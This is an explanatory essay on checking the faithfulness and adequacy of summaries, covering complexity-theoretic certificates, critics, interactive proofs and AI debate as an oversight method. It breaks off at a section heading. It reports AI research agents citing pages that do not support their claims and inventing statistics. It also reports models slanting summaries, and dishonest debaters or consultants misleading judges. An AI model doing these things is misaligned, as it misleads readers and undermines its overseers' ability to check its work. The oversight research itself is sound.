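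Citations that name a web page without quoting it are less reliable. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write reports with links. For the 11 models from the leading companies, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. So a reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page has learned little about whether the claim is faithful.

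When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of searches and other tool calls a model could make from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that were supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and led to relevant pages.

These figures depend heavily on the scoring rules. Onweller and colleagues treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering every uncited sentence before it, and they counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports a range of 78% to 94% from one other benchmark and a best citation quality score of 65% from another. The models in all these tests are also older than the best ones now available. The safest conclusion is that a citation is weak evidence until somebody opens the source.

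A failed citation doesn't always mean that the claim is unfaithful, and a reader who sees only the failed citation can't tell whether it is. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems, found citation recall of 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%, and traced each failure to its cause. In the best of the three, Nvidia's AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in the final reports were claims without support in the material given to the responsible part of the system. The rest were problems with the citations themselves, such as a missing link or one source listed where the claim needed two. In the weakest system, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims, often a precise statistic attached to a source that did not contain it.

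### Misleading summaries made of true quotations

The summary can give a false impression even if every quotation is genuine and supports the sentence next to it. For example, the official might quote passage 90, which records that the driver had once passed a red signal, and then passage 300, which records that the train went past signal 14 just before the crash. Readers will probably blame the driver, because they will not know that, according to passage 301, signal 14 was wrongly showing green.

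A summary can be unfaithful even when all of its text is copied from the source. For *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 such summaries, which 16 programs had produced from 100 news articles. In one example, the source reports that more than 200 people have died trying to climb Mount Everest, and separately that an expedition will remove rubbish from it. A program placed the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", which wrongly suggests that the climbers died cleaning the mountain.

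About 30% of the summaries had at least one problem. Most of these problems were words such as "he" or "but" that referred to something missing. Changes of meaning were rarer. A word such as "that" pointed to the wrong thing in 3.9% of summaries, and a false connection like the one about the climbers appeared in 1.1%. Another 4.9% misled readers in other ways, such as through a biased selection. The programs were simple by current standards, but the result shows that checking each sentence against the source is not enough.

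Current models can slant an account without changing any facts. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular outcome. The second summary included nearly the same facts as the first, but favourable facts tended to come earlier and the wording was kinder to the institution, for example "just $8,900" instead of "$8,900". Because the instructions included the institution's goal, the experiment doesn't show how often models slant summaries unprompted, but *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that several models' news summaries contained more framing than summaries by people.

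Leaving out caveats can be enough to change a decision. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models condense sections of company filings to about 4% of their length. They then asked other models whether the text justified a positive, neutral or negative view of the company. The most likely answer differed between the summary and the full text in 31.5% of cases, compared with 7% when a model read the full text again. Caveats and comparisons made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Restoring the missing caveats and comparisons reversed 37% of the changed decisions, while adding the same number of other facts reversed 16% to 19%.

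A slanted summary can be faithful by the definition used here if the source supports every claim it states. The problem is a claim that readers infer but the summary doesn't state, such as "the report mainly blames the driver". A checker can write that claim out and look for support. But an overall impression is usually a global claim, so passages 90 and 300 cannot certify it, however accurately the official quotes them. The official's omissions also matter, as a question of adequacy.

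### Trees of intermediate summaries

Another way to make a long summary checkable is to keep the intermediate steps. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, did this at OpenAI with versions of GPT-3, which could read only about 1,500 words at a time. The method works as follows:

1. Cut the book into short sections and summarize each one.
2. Join several neighbouring summaries together and summarize the result.
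3. Repeat until one summary covers the whole book.

The result is a tree with the book's text at the bottom and the final summary at the top. The people who trained the model compared summaries at a single point in the tree, using the text or summaries directly below it, so they didn't need to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting each judgement from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much. They also point out that someone who doubts a fact in the summary can trace it down through the tree to the original text.

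Suppose each summary in the inquiry report's tree is 100 words long and covers ten items from the level below. The 1,000 passages then need 100 section summaries, 10 chapter summaries and one final summary, for a total of 111. Checking one summary against its ten inputs means reading about 1,100 words, which takes under five minutes.

Checking the entire tree means reading about 122,000 words, more than the report itself contains. The tree does not reduce the total work, but it lets 111 people share it, and none of them has to keep the whole report in mind. Spot checks are no more powerful than before. If one of the 111 summaries is bad, checking ten at random finds it 9% of the time.

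Even if all 111 summaries are faithful to their inputs, the final one can be unfaithful to the report. Suppose passage 640 mentions in half a sentence that the operator acknowledged the warning. The section summary, limited to 100 words, leaves this out without making a false claim. The chapter summaries then mention no reply, so the final summary's false statement that there was none appears to follow from them, and every check against the level below succeeds.

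To avoid this, the checkers would have to decide on the question first. Each of 100 readers could look through ten passages for a reply and answer yes or no. One correct "yes" would show that there was a reply, but showing that there was none would take 100 correct "no" answers. Every question that nobody thought to ask the first time would also require another complete reading of the report. Wu and colleagues found that their book summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context, which suggests that a reader of one section often can't tell what will matter later.

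AI research systems now build similar trees when some models search and take notes while others write the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone. Their method checks each step only against its own inputs, which avoids comparing every sentence with hundreds of full documents. If a sentence passes, they check the step that supplied its evidence, and continue down until they find an error or reach the original page. They describe cases in which a model near the bottom invented a claim and the models above it repeated it faithfully, so checking only the last step would have approved the claim.

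Summaries of a single document were the most reliable part of these systems, with mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences in one system and 14.9% in another. When AI-Q summarized all the documents from a search together, 62% of sampled sentences had mistakes. Hirsch and colleagues then changed AI-Q so that the model writing the report received extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes. Over 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors were about four points, so some of that gain may be chance, but the share of citations that were accurate also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1%.

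## Checking that a summary is acceptable versus that it is the best possible

An answer is feasible if it meets every stated constraint. A feasible answer is optimal if no other feasible answer scores higher. A checker can confirm that the official's summary of the railway inquiry makes at most 20 claims by counting them, but to confirm that it is the best such summary, the checker has to show that no other summary within that limit is better. Omissions are likewise harder to check than false claims, because the checker has to compare the summary with what it could have contained.

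### Short tours and the shortest tour

In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman has to visit every town on a map once and return home. Suppose there are four towns, P, Q, R and S, with these roads between them:

| Road | PQ | QR | RS | SP | PR | QS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in km | 20 | 25 | 28 | 23 | 30 | 33 |

The tour P–Q–R–S–P proves that there is a tour under 100 km, because its four roads add up to 96 km. With n towns, the checker adds n numbers, so a short tour is its own certificate, and the question of whether a tour under a given length exists is in NP.

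The 96 km tour of the four towns is the shortest possible, because there are only two other tours and both are 111 km long. With 20 towns there are about 6 × 10^16 tours, and a statement such as "no tour is shorter than 96 km" covers all of them. It is a coNP statement because a single shorter tour would refute it. Nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would confirm such a statement for every map.

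The statement "the shortest tour is exactly 96 km" combines an NP statement, that some tour is at most 96 km long, with a coNP statement, that no tour is shorter than 96 km. *The Polynomial Hierarchy*, a chapter of Christos Papadimitriou's textbook on complexity, places it in DP, the class of problems where "yes" means that an NP statement and a coNP statement both hold. Rothe (2024), in *Cryptocomplexity II*, credits the class to a 1984 paper by Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis.

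DP is different from the overlap of NP and coNP, though people often confuse them. Whether a number is composite is a question in the overlap, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates. A "yes" to a DP question may have a short certificate for only half of what it asserts. The textbook shows how to turn any two logical formulas into a map with n towns whose shortest tour has length n if both formulas are satisfiable, n + 1 if only the second is, n + 2 if only the first is, and n + 3 if neither is. A short certificate that the length is exactly n + 2 would also prove that the second formula is unsatisfiable, and most theorists doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has such a short proof.

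Finding the length of the shortest tour is not much harder than answering the threshold question, at least by the coarse standard of polynomial time. If the length is a whole number of kilometres below a million, a program can find it by asking "is there a tour of at most this length?" 20 times, halving the range each time. A fast method for the threshold question would therefore give a fast method for finding the shortest length. The two questions differ more in the evidence that can accompany an answer.

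### Optimal answers that have certificates

Some optimal answers do come with a short proof. Suppose trains run from a depot to a port through two junctions, X and Y. Each line has a limit, and somebody proposes this timetable:

| Line | Limit, trains per hour | Trains in the timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to X | 10 | 8 |
| Depot to Y | 5 | 5 |
| X to Y | 2 | 2 |
| X to port | 6 | 6 |
| Y to port | 9 | 7 |

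Thirteen trains an hour reach the port. No timetable can do better, because every route from the depot to the port uses the line from the depot to Y, from X to Y or from X to the port, and together these three lines carry at most 5 + 2 + 6 = 13 trains an hour. Mathematicians call such a set of lines a cut. They proved in the 1950s that the maximum flow through a network always equals the capacity of its smallest cut, so a best timetable always has a certificate of this kind.

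Edmonds (1965), in *Minimum Partition of a Matroid Into Independent Subsets*, called this idea the "principle of the absolute supervisor". The supervisor asks an assistant for the best answer and for extra information that makes it easy to confirm that nothing beats that answer. The assistant may have to work extremely hard to find either. Edmonds also discusses a theorem by Dénes König, which applies to staff rotas. A rota that gives three people one shift each is the largest possible if every permitted pairing of a person with a shift involves Ann, Ben or the night shift, since a rota can use each of these only once. König's theorem guarantees that the largest rota has such a list of people and shifts, with as many entries as the rota has pairings.

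Both theorems follow from linear-programming duality. A linear program is the problem of making a weighted sum, such as the total number of trains, as large as possible, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same quantities. Anyone can multiply these limits by chosen numbers (non-negative ones, for upper limits) and add the results to get an upper bound. In the railway example, the multipliers are 1 for the three lines in the cut and 0 for the other two. By the duality theorem, if a best value exists, some multipliers give a bound equal to it, and those multipliers are the certificate.

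A similar argument proves that the 96 km tour is the shortest. Give P and Q an allowance of 10 km each, R 15 km and S 13 km. Every road is at least as long as the combined allowances of the two towns it connects. For example, PR is 30 km long, and the allowances of P and R total 25 km. A tour uses two roads at every town, so its length is at least twice the sum of all the allowances, which is 2 × 48 = 96 km.

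Allowances alone often give a bound below the length of the shortest tour, because the linear program may use half of a road, which a salesman can't do. Suppose six towns form two clusters of three, with 1 km between towns in the same cluster and 100 km between the clusters. The shortest tour is 204 km, but the best allowances, half a kilometre each, give a lower bound of only 6 km. Adding the rule that every tour must cross between the clusters at least twice raises the bound to 204 km. Programs for large maps add thousands of such rules. If the bound is still too low, they divide the tours into cases, such as those that use a certain road and those that don't, and prove a bound for each case.

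Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009), in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*, published a proof that a tour is the shortest possible. Finding the solution had taken more than 136 years of processor time. Checking the proof took 568.9 hours, or about 24 days, roughly 2,000 times less. The certificate is a 32-megabyte file, and the program that checks it has 6,646 lines. The program spent nearly all of its time on 826 rules that matched no known pattern, because it had to verify each one by solving a smaller travelling salesman problem. A 1954 proof for 49 American cities was short enough to check by hand. But the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of cities, so no one can guarantee a short certificate for every map.

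Proving that a tour is optimal can take much longer than finding it. In December 2024, Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. He had a good tour within an hour and a better one the next day, with a total walking time of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days. A program can confirm that total in a fraction of a second. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, proving that the tour was optimal took about two more months. The whole computation used some 44 years of processor time. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeros, so the proof did not go through them one by one.

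### Complete lists

Claiming that a list is complete is much like claiming that an answer is optimal. Suppose a shape is described by its flat sides, as a cube is by the inequalities 0 ≤ x, y, z ≤ 1, and someone lists its corners. Each entry is easy to check. For example, (1, 1, 0) is a corner because it satisfies all six inequalities and meets three of them with equality, one in each direction. If the list has only seven entries, the missing corner proves that it is incomplete. Confirming that a list is complete requires ruling out any further corners. This is easy for a cube, which has eight, but there is no such simple count for irregular shapes in many dimensions.

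In *Generating All Vertices of a Polyhedron Is Hard*, Khachiyan, Boros and colleagues (2008) proved that deciding whether a list of a polyhedron's corners is missing any is NP-complete if the polyhedron may extend to infinity in some directions. Confirming that the list is complete is therefore coNP-complete. For polyhedra of finite size, confirming completeness is coNP-complete if the list may also contain points outside the polyhedron. They left open the finite case in which every entry is a corner.

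The proof is about round trips in a network where each one-way link has a cost, which may be negative. A currency trader might want a list of all round trips with a negative total cost, because each makes a profit. A standard algorithm quickly finds one if any exist, and anyone can check a proposed trip by adding up its costs. But deciding whether a list is missing any is NP-complete, even if every link costs either 1 or −1.

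Checking that a list is complete is also not much easier than producing it. Khachiyan and colleagues explain that, for a broad family of problems, one can produce the full list in time polynomial in the length of the input and the list if and only if one can take any partial list and quickly either find a missing item or confirm that there is none.

In other cases, checking an answer is hard and finding one is even harder. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* considers programs that translate every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. A single mistranslated input proves such a program wrong, but confirming that it is right on all inputs of a given length is coNP-complete, even if a simple circuit can decide both problems. Deciding whether any correct program of a given size exists is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

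If the official describes the list in the inquiry summary as "every warning that the operator ignored", that is a claim that the list is complete. Two passage numbers beside each warning would certify that it belongs on the list, but not that the list is complete. Even without the word "every", the minister will probably assume that the official left out nothing important.

### Choosing sentences to cover facts

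A summary can only be the best possible according to some score. *A Study of Global Inference Algorithms in Multi-Document Summarization* (McDonald, 2007) scores summaries made of sentences chosen from the source documents. The score adds up the relevance of each chosen sentence and subtracts a penalty for repetition between each pair. McDonald proved that finding the summary with the highest score within a length limit is NP-hard.

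Lin and Bilmes (2011) observed in *A Class of Submodular Functions for Document Summarization* that many existing methods use scores with diminishing returns, meaning that a sentence adds less to a summary that already covers more. The simplest such score gives each fact a weight and adds up the weights of the facts that the chosen sentences cover, counting each fact once.

For example, suppose a source contains six facts with weights A = 5, B = 4, C = 4, D = 3, E = 2 and F = 1. Its five sentences state the pairs of facts AB, AC, CD, BE and DF, and the summary has room for two sentences. AC and BE together cover A, B, C and E, whose weights add up to a score of 15. If the reader asked for a score of at least 14, this sum is enough to show that the summary is acceptable. But it is not the best possible summary, because AB and CD together cover A, B, C and D and score 16.

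An editor could easily miss this improvement because it appears only if both sentences change at once. There are six ways to replace one sentence of the first pair, and none of them scores more than 13. This kind of check can fail badly for tours. In *Some Complexity Results for the Traveling Salesman Problem*, Papadimitriou and Steiglitz (1976) proved that, unless P = NP, any method that keeps moving to a better neighbouring tour until there is none can stop arbitrarily far from the shortest tour if its individual steps are fast.

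With five sentences, a checker can confirm that 16 is the maximum by scoring all ten pairs. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose 5 sentences out of 50, and a computer can still score them all. Choosing 20 passages from the inquiry report's 1,000 allows about 3.4 × 10^41 combinations, too many for a computer to score one by one.

Diminishing returns provide a cheap upper bound that avoids listing the alternatives:

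1. Add the sentences of the best pair, whichever they are, to the pair already chosen. The combined set covers at least as much as the best pair does alone.
2. Each added sentence raises the score by no more than it would if it were the only addition, because a fact counts only once.
3. The best score is therefore at most the current score plus the two largest gains that any remaining sentences offer.

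For AC with BE, adding DF would gain 4 and adding CD would gain 3, so the bound is 15 + 4 + 3 = 22. This is loose because it counts D twice. For AB with CD, the largest gains are 2 from BE and 1 from DF, so the bound is 16 + 2 + 1 = 19. This only equals the total weight of all six facts, and it doesn't rule out a pair that scores 17, 18 or 19. The bound is likely to be more useful for a long source, where no short summary comes close to covering everything.

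Lin and Bilmes also cite a guarantee for the greedy method, which repeatedly takes the sentence with the largest gain. If all sentences count equally towards the limit, this method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a larger share in general unless P = NP. In the example, AB and AC tie for the largest gain at the first step. Starting with AB leads to a score of 16, and starting with AC leads to 15.

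Linear-programming duality can close the gap between 16 and 19. Split each weight into two parts:

| Fact | Weight | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first parts add up to 8, so no summary can get more than 8 from them. The second parts add up to 3 in the sentence AC and 4 in each of the others, so two sentences can get at most 8 from them. No pair can therefore score more than 16, and AB with CD is optimal because it scores 16. The table is a certificate that lets a checker confirm this without looking at any other pair.

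Splitting the weights doesn't always prove that a summary is the best possible. Suppose a source has four sentences and six facts of weight 1, and each pair of sentences shares one fact that the other two lack. Any two sentences cover exactly five facts, but no way of splitting the weights proves a bound below six. This is because the linear program allows fractions of sentences, and half of each sentence is enough to cover every fact. A program then has to divide the possibilities into cases, as it does for tours, and the proof can become very long.

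### Disagreement about what matters

All of this assumes somebody has fixed the weights. McDonald calls the scores in his formulation "completely arbitrary" and leaves them to experts in the subject. In his tests on news stories, he scored a sentence's relevance by how early it came in its article and how many words it shared with the whole collection. An exact solver then found the best-scoring summary, and a faster approximate method found a good one.

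McDonald compared the results with summaries by people using ROUGE-1, the percentage of words in the human summaries that the program's summary also contains. For summaries of 100 words, the exact optimum got 34.6 and the approximation 34.8. At 50 and 200 words, the optimum led by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. McDonald attributed this to an overly crude penalty for repetition, which took points off two sentences about different events for naming the same person or place. A reader would learn very little from a proof that a summary is optimal for a score like this.

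ROUGE scores can also be misleading. *The ICSI Summarization System at TAC 2008* (Gillick, Favre and Hakkani-Tür, 2008) describes two versions of an optimizing program entered in a competition. The version that could also shorten sentences got high ROUGE scores but lower marks from human judges.

In the worked example, both pairs cover A, B and C, so the second pair is better only if D matters more than E. If the reader valued E at 4 instead of 2, the first pair would score 17 and the second 16. The proof that the first pair is not the best is therefore conclusive only for someone who accepts the weights.

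A critic who accuses the official of leaving something out has the same difficulty. Suppose passage 455 of the report records that the operator had halved its signal inspections, and none of the 20 claims mentions this. Anyone can confirm the omission in a few minutes by reading that passage and the summary. But to show that the summary is inadequate, the critic must also show that the minister needed that fact, and needed it more than at least one of the facts included, which the official can dispute.

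One test is to show the minister the omitted passage. If it changes the decision about reopening the line, the official can hardly keep denying that it mattered. Lee and colleagues applied a similar test to summaries of company filings by restoring missing caveats and checking whether a model's assessment of the company changed. Somebody still has to read the report to find the omission before the test can be used.

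Adequacy is more than a matter of taste. A critic has a very strong case if the summary omits the ignored warning. The case is weaker if the omitted fact is about as important as the ones the official included, as with D and E.

### When good enough will do

Few readers need the best possible summary. If the minister only needs one that is good enough, the question is again one of feasibility, and the checker no longer has to compare the summary with every alternative. Lin and Bilmes describe a version of the problem in which the program looks for the shortest set of sentences that reaches a required level of coverage. They preferred to fix the length instead, because a summary that reaches that level may be too long. Their scoring rule still has a threshold for each passage, beyond which further coverage adds nothing to the score. This threshold significantly improved their summaries.

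The good-enough standard works best if the reader can list requirements in advance. Suppose the minister wants to know what caused the crash, whether anyone had warned the operator, and whether the fault still exists. A checker can look for the answers among the 20 claims in a couple of minutes, then use the official's passage numbers to confirm that each answer is faithful. The checker doesn't have to decide whether a different summary would have been better.

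A threshold can also be set relative to the best possible score. In the worked example, AB with CD scores 16 and no pair can score more than 19, so a checker knows, even without the table of split weights, that this pair achieves at least 84% of the maximum. For the tour through 85,900 cities, Applegate and colleagues had a bound within 0.0007% of the tour's length before they divided the tours into cases, which would be close enough for most travellers. But these guarantees also need exact scores, which a minister who asks for "most of what matters" has not supplied.

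Other requirements only look like simple thresholds. "Mention every ignored warning" requires a complete list. A minister who has never heard about the inspections can't put them on a list of questions, but could cover such surprises by adding "and anything else that would change my decision". To check that requirement, somebody has to consider all 1,000 passages with the minister's decision in mind.

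## Using a critic or an opponent when there is no certificate

Someone who has no certificate for an answer can ask a critic to look for flaws in it. Many flaws, such as a claim that a single passage contradicts, are quick to confirm once the critic has pointed them out. If a competent critic finds no flaws, that is some evidence that the answer is sound, and the evidence is stronger the more reliably the critic finds flaws that are there.

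### What a critic's silence is worth

Suppose one in ten of the official's summaries has a serious flaw. A critic finds 70% of such flaws and never persuades anyone of a flaw that isn't there. Out of 1,000 summaries, 100 are flawed. The critic catches 70 of those, misses 30, and has no objection to the 900 sound ones. So 930 summaries pass, and 30 of them, or 3.2%, are flawed. In general, if p is the probability of a flaw beforehand and d is the critic's detection rate, silence lowers the probability to

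p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

| Critic's detection rate | Chance of a flaw after silence, if it was 10% | If it was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.9% | 46.8% |
| 27% | 7.5% | 42.2% |
| 45% | 5.8% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 23.1% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 4.8% |

If a second critic with the same 70% rate also finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 3.2% to 1.0%, but only when the two critics miss different flaws. Suppose the first critic misses 30% because finding those flaws requires knowledge of railway signalling. If the second knows no more about signalling, its silence adds no evidence. Two copies of one AI model are probably close to that case.

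The usual way to measure a detection rate is to plant flaws and count how many the critic finds. Real flaws may be harder to spot than planted ones, and a critic who doesn't want to offend the official may find even fewer of them.

### Interactive proofs

Complexity theorists found a way to get much stronger assurance from a conversation, called an interactive proof. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak checker of a claim, and the checker asks random questions that the prover can't predict. Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that interactive proofs exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Theorists write this result as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, so it includes many claims with no known short certificate.

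One such claim is that no choice of true and false satisfies a given formula, which means that the number of satisfying choices is zero. The sum-check protocol lets a checker verify a count like this. For example, three of the four possible choices satisfy the formula "x or y". With 1 for true and 0 for false, x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over all four choices is the count, 3.

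1. The prover says that the total is 3.
2. The prover adds up over y only, leaves x open, and sends the result, x + 1.
3. The checker confirms that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
4. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's expression gives 6, so the prover now has to show that the total over y is 6 when x is 5.
5. The prover sends 5 − 4y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
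6. The checker picks y = 7, for which 5 − 4y is −23, and puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the original expression. That also gives −23, so the checker accepts.

The true expression, x + 1, has values at 0 and 1 that add up to 3. A prover who claims that the total is 4 needs a different expression whose values add up to 4, such as 2x + 1, which agrees with the true one only at x = 0. If the checker randomly picks 5, the prover has to defend 11 when the true value is 6, so the prover is left with another false claim with one variable fewer. The last step exposes the false claim unless the checker randomly picks a number at which a false expression and the true one agree.

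Real versions work with remainders after division by a large prime. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, a prime just above 2^100 keeps the chance of accepting a false count below one in 10^26. The checker does little work, but an honest prover may have to add up 2^100 terms.

The protocol depends on evaluating the question at x = 5, where x is neither true nor false. That makes sense for a polynomial but not for human judgement. A minister can say whether a summary is better with a certain fact in it, but not what the verdict would be if the fact were "included" to degree 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that may consult a black box, which is how they model human judgement.

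A single prover can still help in some of these cases. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs interactive proofs for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, so the checker can spot-check those answers. "Most passages deal with maintenance" qualifies if well over half of them do, but "No passage records a reply" doesn't, because one wrong answer overturns it.

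### Debate between two models

Adding an opponent avoids the black-box problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI models argue for different answers while a human judge, acting as the checker, picks the winner. One of its examples is counting primes. In a small version, the task is to count the primes below 100, of which there are 25. Suppose Alice says there are 26 because she counts 91 as prime.

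1. Alice has to split her total. She says that 15 of the primes are below 50 and 11 are from 50 to 99.
2. At least one part of a false total must be false. Bob challenges the 11, since the true number is 10.
3. Alice splits again, into 6 primes from 50 to 74 and 5 from 75 to 99. Bob challenges the 5.
4. After at most seven splits they reach the single number 91. The judge divides it by 7, gets 13, and Bob wins.

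The judge added a few pairs of numbers and tested one number. A debate about the primes below a billion would take about 30 splits. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) generalises this by showing that, for any question a debate can settle, the judge needs to look at only about log n places in the debate.

The turns in a debate correspond to alternating "there is" and "for every" conditions. Alice needs a statement that survives every reply by Bob, who needs only one reply that defeats it. Irving and colleagues showed that each added turn lets a polynomial-time judge decide problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, and that the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the input. These results assume that both sides play perfectly, but for numbers with hundreds of digits, Bob could not know the true counts without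 an astronomical amount of work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that assumption for questions that a person could settle with a long but feasible written argument. One model writes the whole argument, the other challenges a step, and a human judges that step. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. For instance, a person training a model to write contracts might judge a few sentences of each contract instead of reading all of it.

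### Flaws that nobody can locate

Models can save a lot of work by spelling out only the disputed parts of an argument, as Alice and Bob did, instead of writing out every step. But this brings back a problem that Beth Barnes and colleagues encountered in experiments in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments.

Suppose Alice says that the product of two secret 1,000-digit primes is prime. A fast test shows that she is wrong. But she divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into ten ranges and says that none of the ten contains a factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. To find out which, Bob would have to factor the number, which neither he nor Alice can do. If he guesses, he is right one time in ten, and he must guess again at every further split.

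*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob give probabilities instead of finding the flaw. Here he says that exactly one range contains a factor, with a 10% chance for each. Alice then has to pick a range and say whether his figure is too high or too low, and she gains or loses in proportion to the error. If she picks a range at random and says that 10% is too high, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. She therefore gains nothing on average from an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate.

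Some sound arguments also lose in this kind of debate, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of an argument. The conclusion must therefore hold up despite small doubts about each part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. (They corrected the definition in July 2026, after finding an error in the original theorem.) If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For "none of the 1,000 passages records a reply", ρ is 1,000, because a doubt of a tenth of a per cent about each passage is enough to undermine the conclusion. This kind of debate is therefore least useful for the claims that take the most reading to certify.

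### Where prose breaks the premises

The prime-counting debate works because the claim is exact, a false total always has a false part, and the judge can decide the last step. Arguments about summaries can lack all three properties. "The summary leaves out nothing the minister needed" is not an exact claim. The summary that blamed the driver by quoting passages 90 and 300 was misleading as a whole, although every sentence in it had support.

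A judge who is right about 99 numbers out of 100 still gives little protection against a dishonest debater, because the debater chooses where the argument ends up. Many people mistake 91 for a prime. If the judge does too, Alice can win every time by putting the lie there, even if the judge makes no other mistake below 100. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate depends on the premise that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and that only experiments can show where this holds.

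### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of the simplest arrangement, a critic without a debate. The researchers trained OpenAI models to write summaries on a set topic and to criticise them. They then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, with or without eight critiques from a model. A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others, and in one set the writer had planted a flaw that was hard to detect.

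People with help found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it. They also found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%. The writers of the misleading summaries judged about the same share of critiques to be valid in both conditions (71% and 73%), so people with help were not just accepting bad critiques. Still, in the table above, when a check with a 45% detection rate finds no flaw, the chance of one falls only from 10% to 5.8%. The texts were also short enough for people to deal with in about ten minutes.

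Saunders and colleagues also measured how well a model can point out flaws that it can detect. They drew two summaries from the same model and chose between them in one of two ways. They either used the model's own rating of whether each summary was flawed, or had the model critique each summary and people judge how serious the flaw was. Both methods beat choosing at random, but the ratings picked better summaries than the critiques did, and larger models did not close the gap.

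Ratings also did better than critiques in 3-SAT, where a critic only has to name one false clause. This gap means that a model can rate a summary as flawed without being able to produce a useful critique of it. For addition and multiple-choice reading questions, critiques did better than ratings. Some of the gap may be spurious, because a model could learn to recognise the style of writers who tend to make mistakes.

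### Debates about a text the judge can't read

The best-known successes of debate come from tests in which the judge could not see the source. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions with one right and one wrong answer about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Two people with access to the story each argued for a different answer. They could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as word for word, so the judge could trust the quoted words but not the argument around them. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge talked to one expert, who defended the wrong answer half the time.

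Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. A lone expert arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest expert. An opponent can supply that evidence, just as somebody who had read the inquiry report could answer passage 300 with passage 301. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate made no clear difference (judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies), partly because GPT-4 was bad at choosing quotations and at defending wrong answers.

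In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between AI models helped judges answer questions more accurately. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 60%, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, against 48%. Fleming later repeated the experiment on a small scale, without making the debaters more persuasive, and also found that debate helped.

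When the judge can read the source, the advantage mostly shrinks or disappears, which suggests that the debaters helped mainly by finding the right passage. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the hidden text an artificial barrier. The criticism is fair if the aim is to supervise an AI system that reasons better than its judge, but it matters less for the minister, who has no time to read the report.

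### Results from 2025 and 2026

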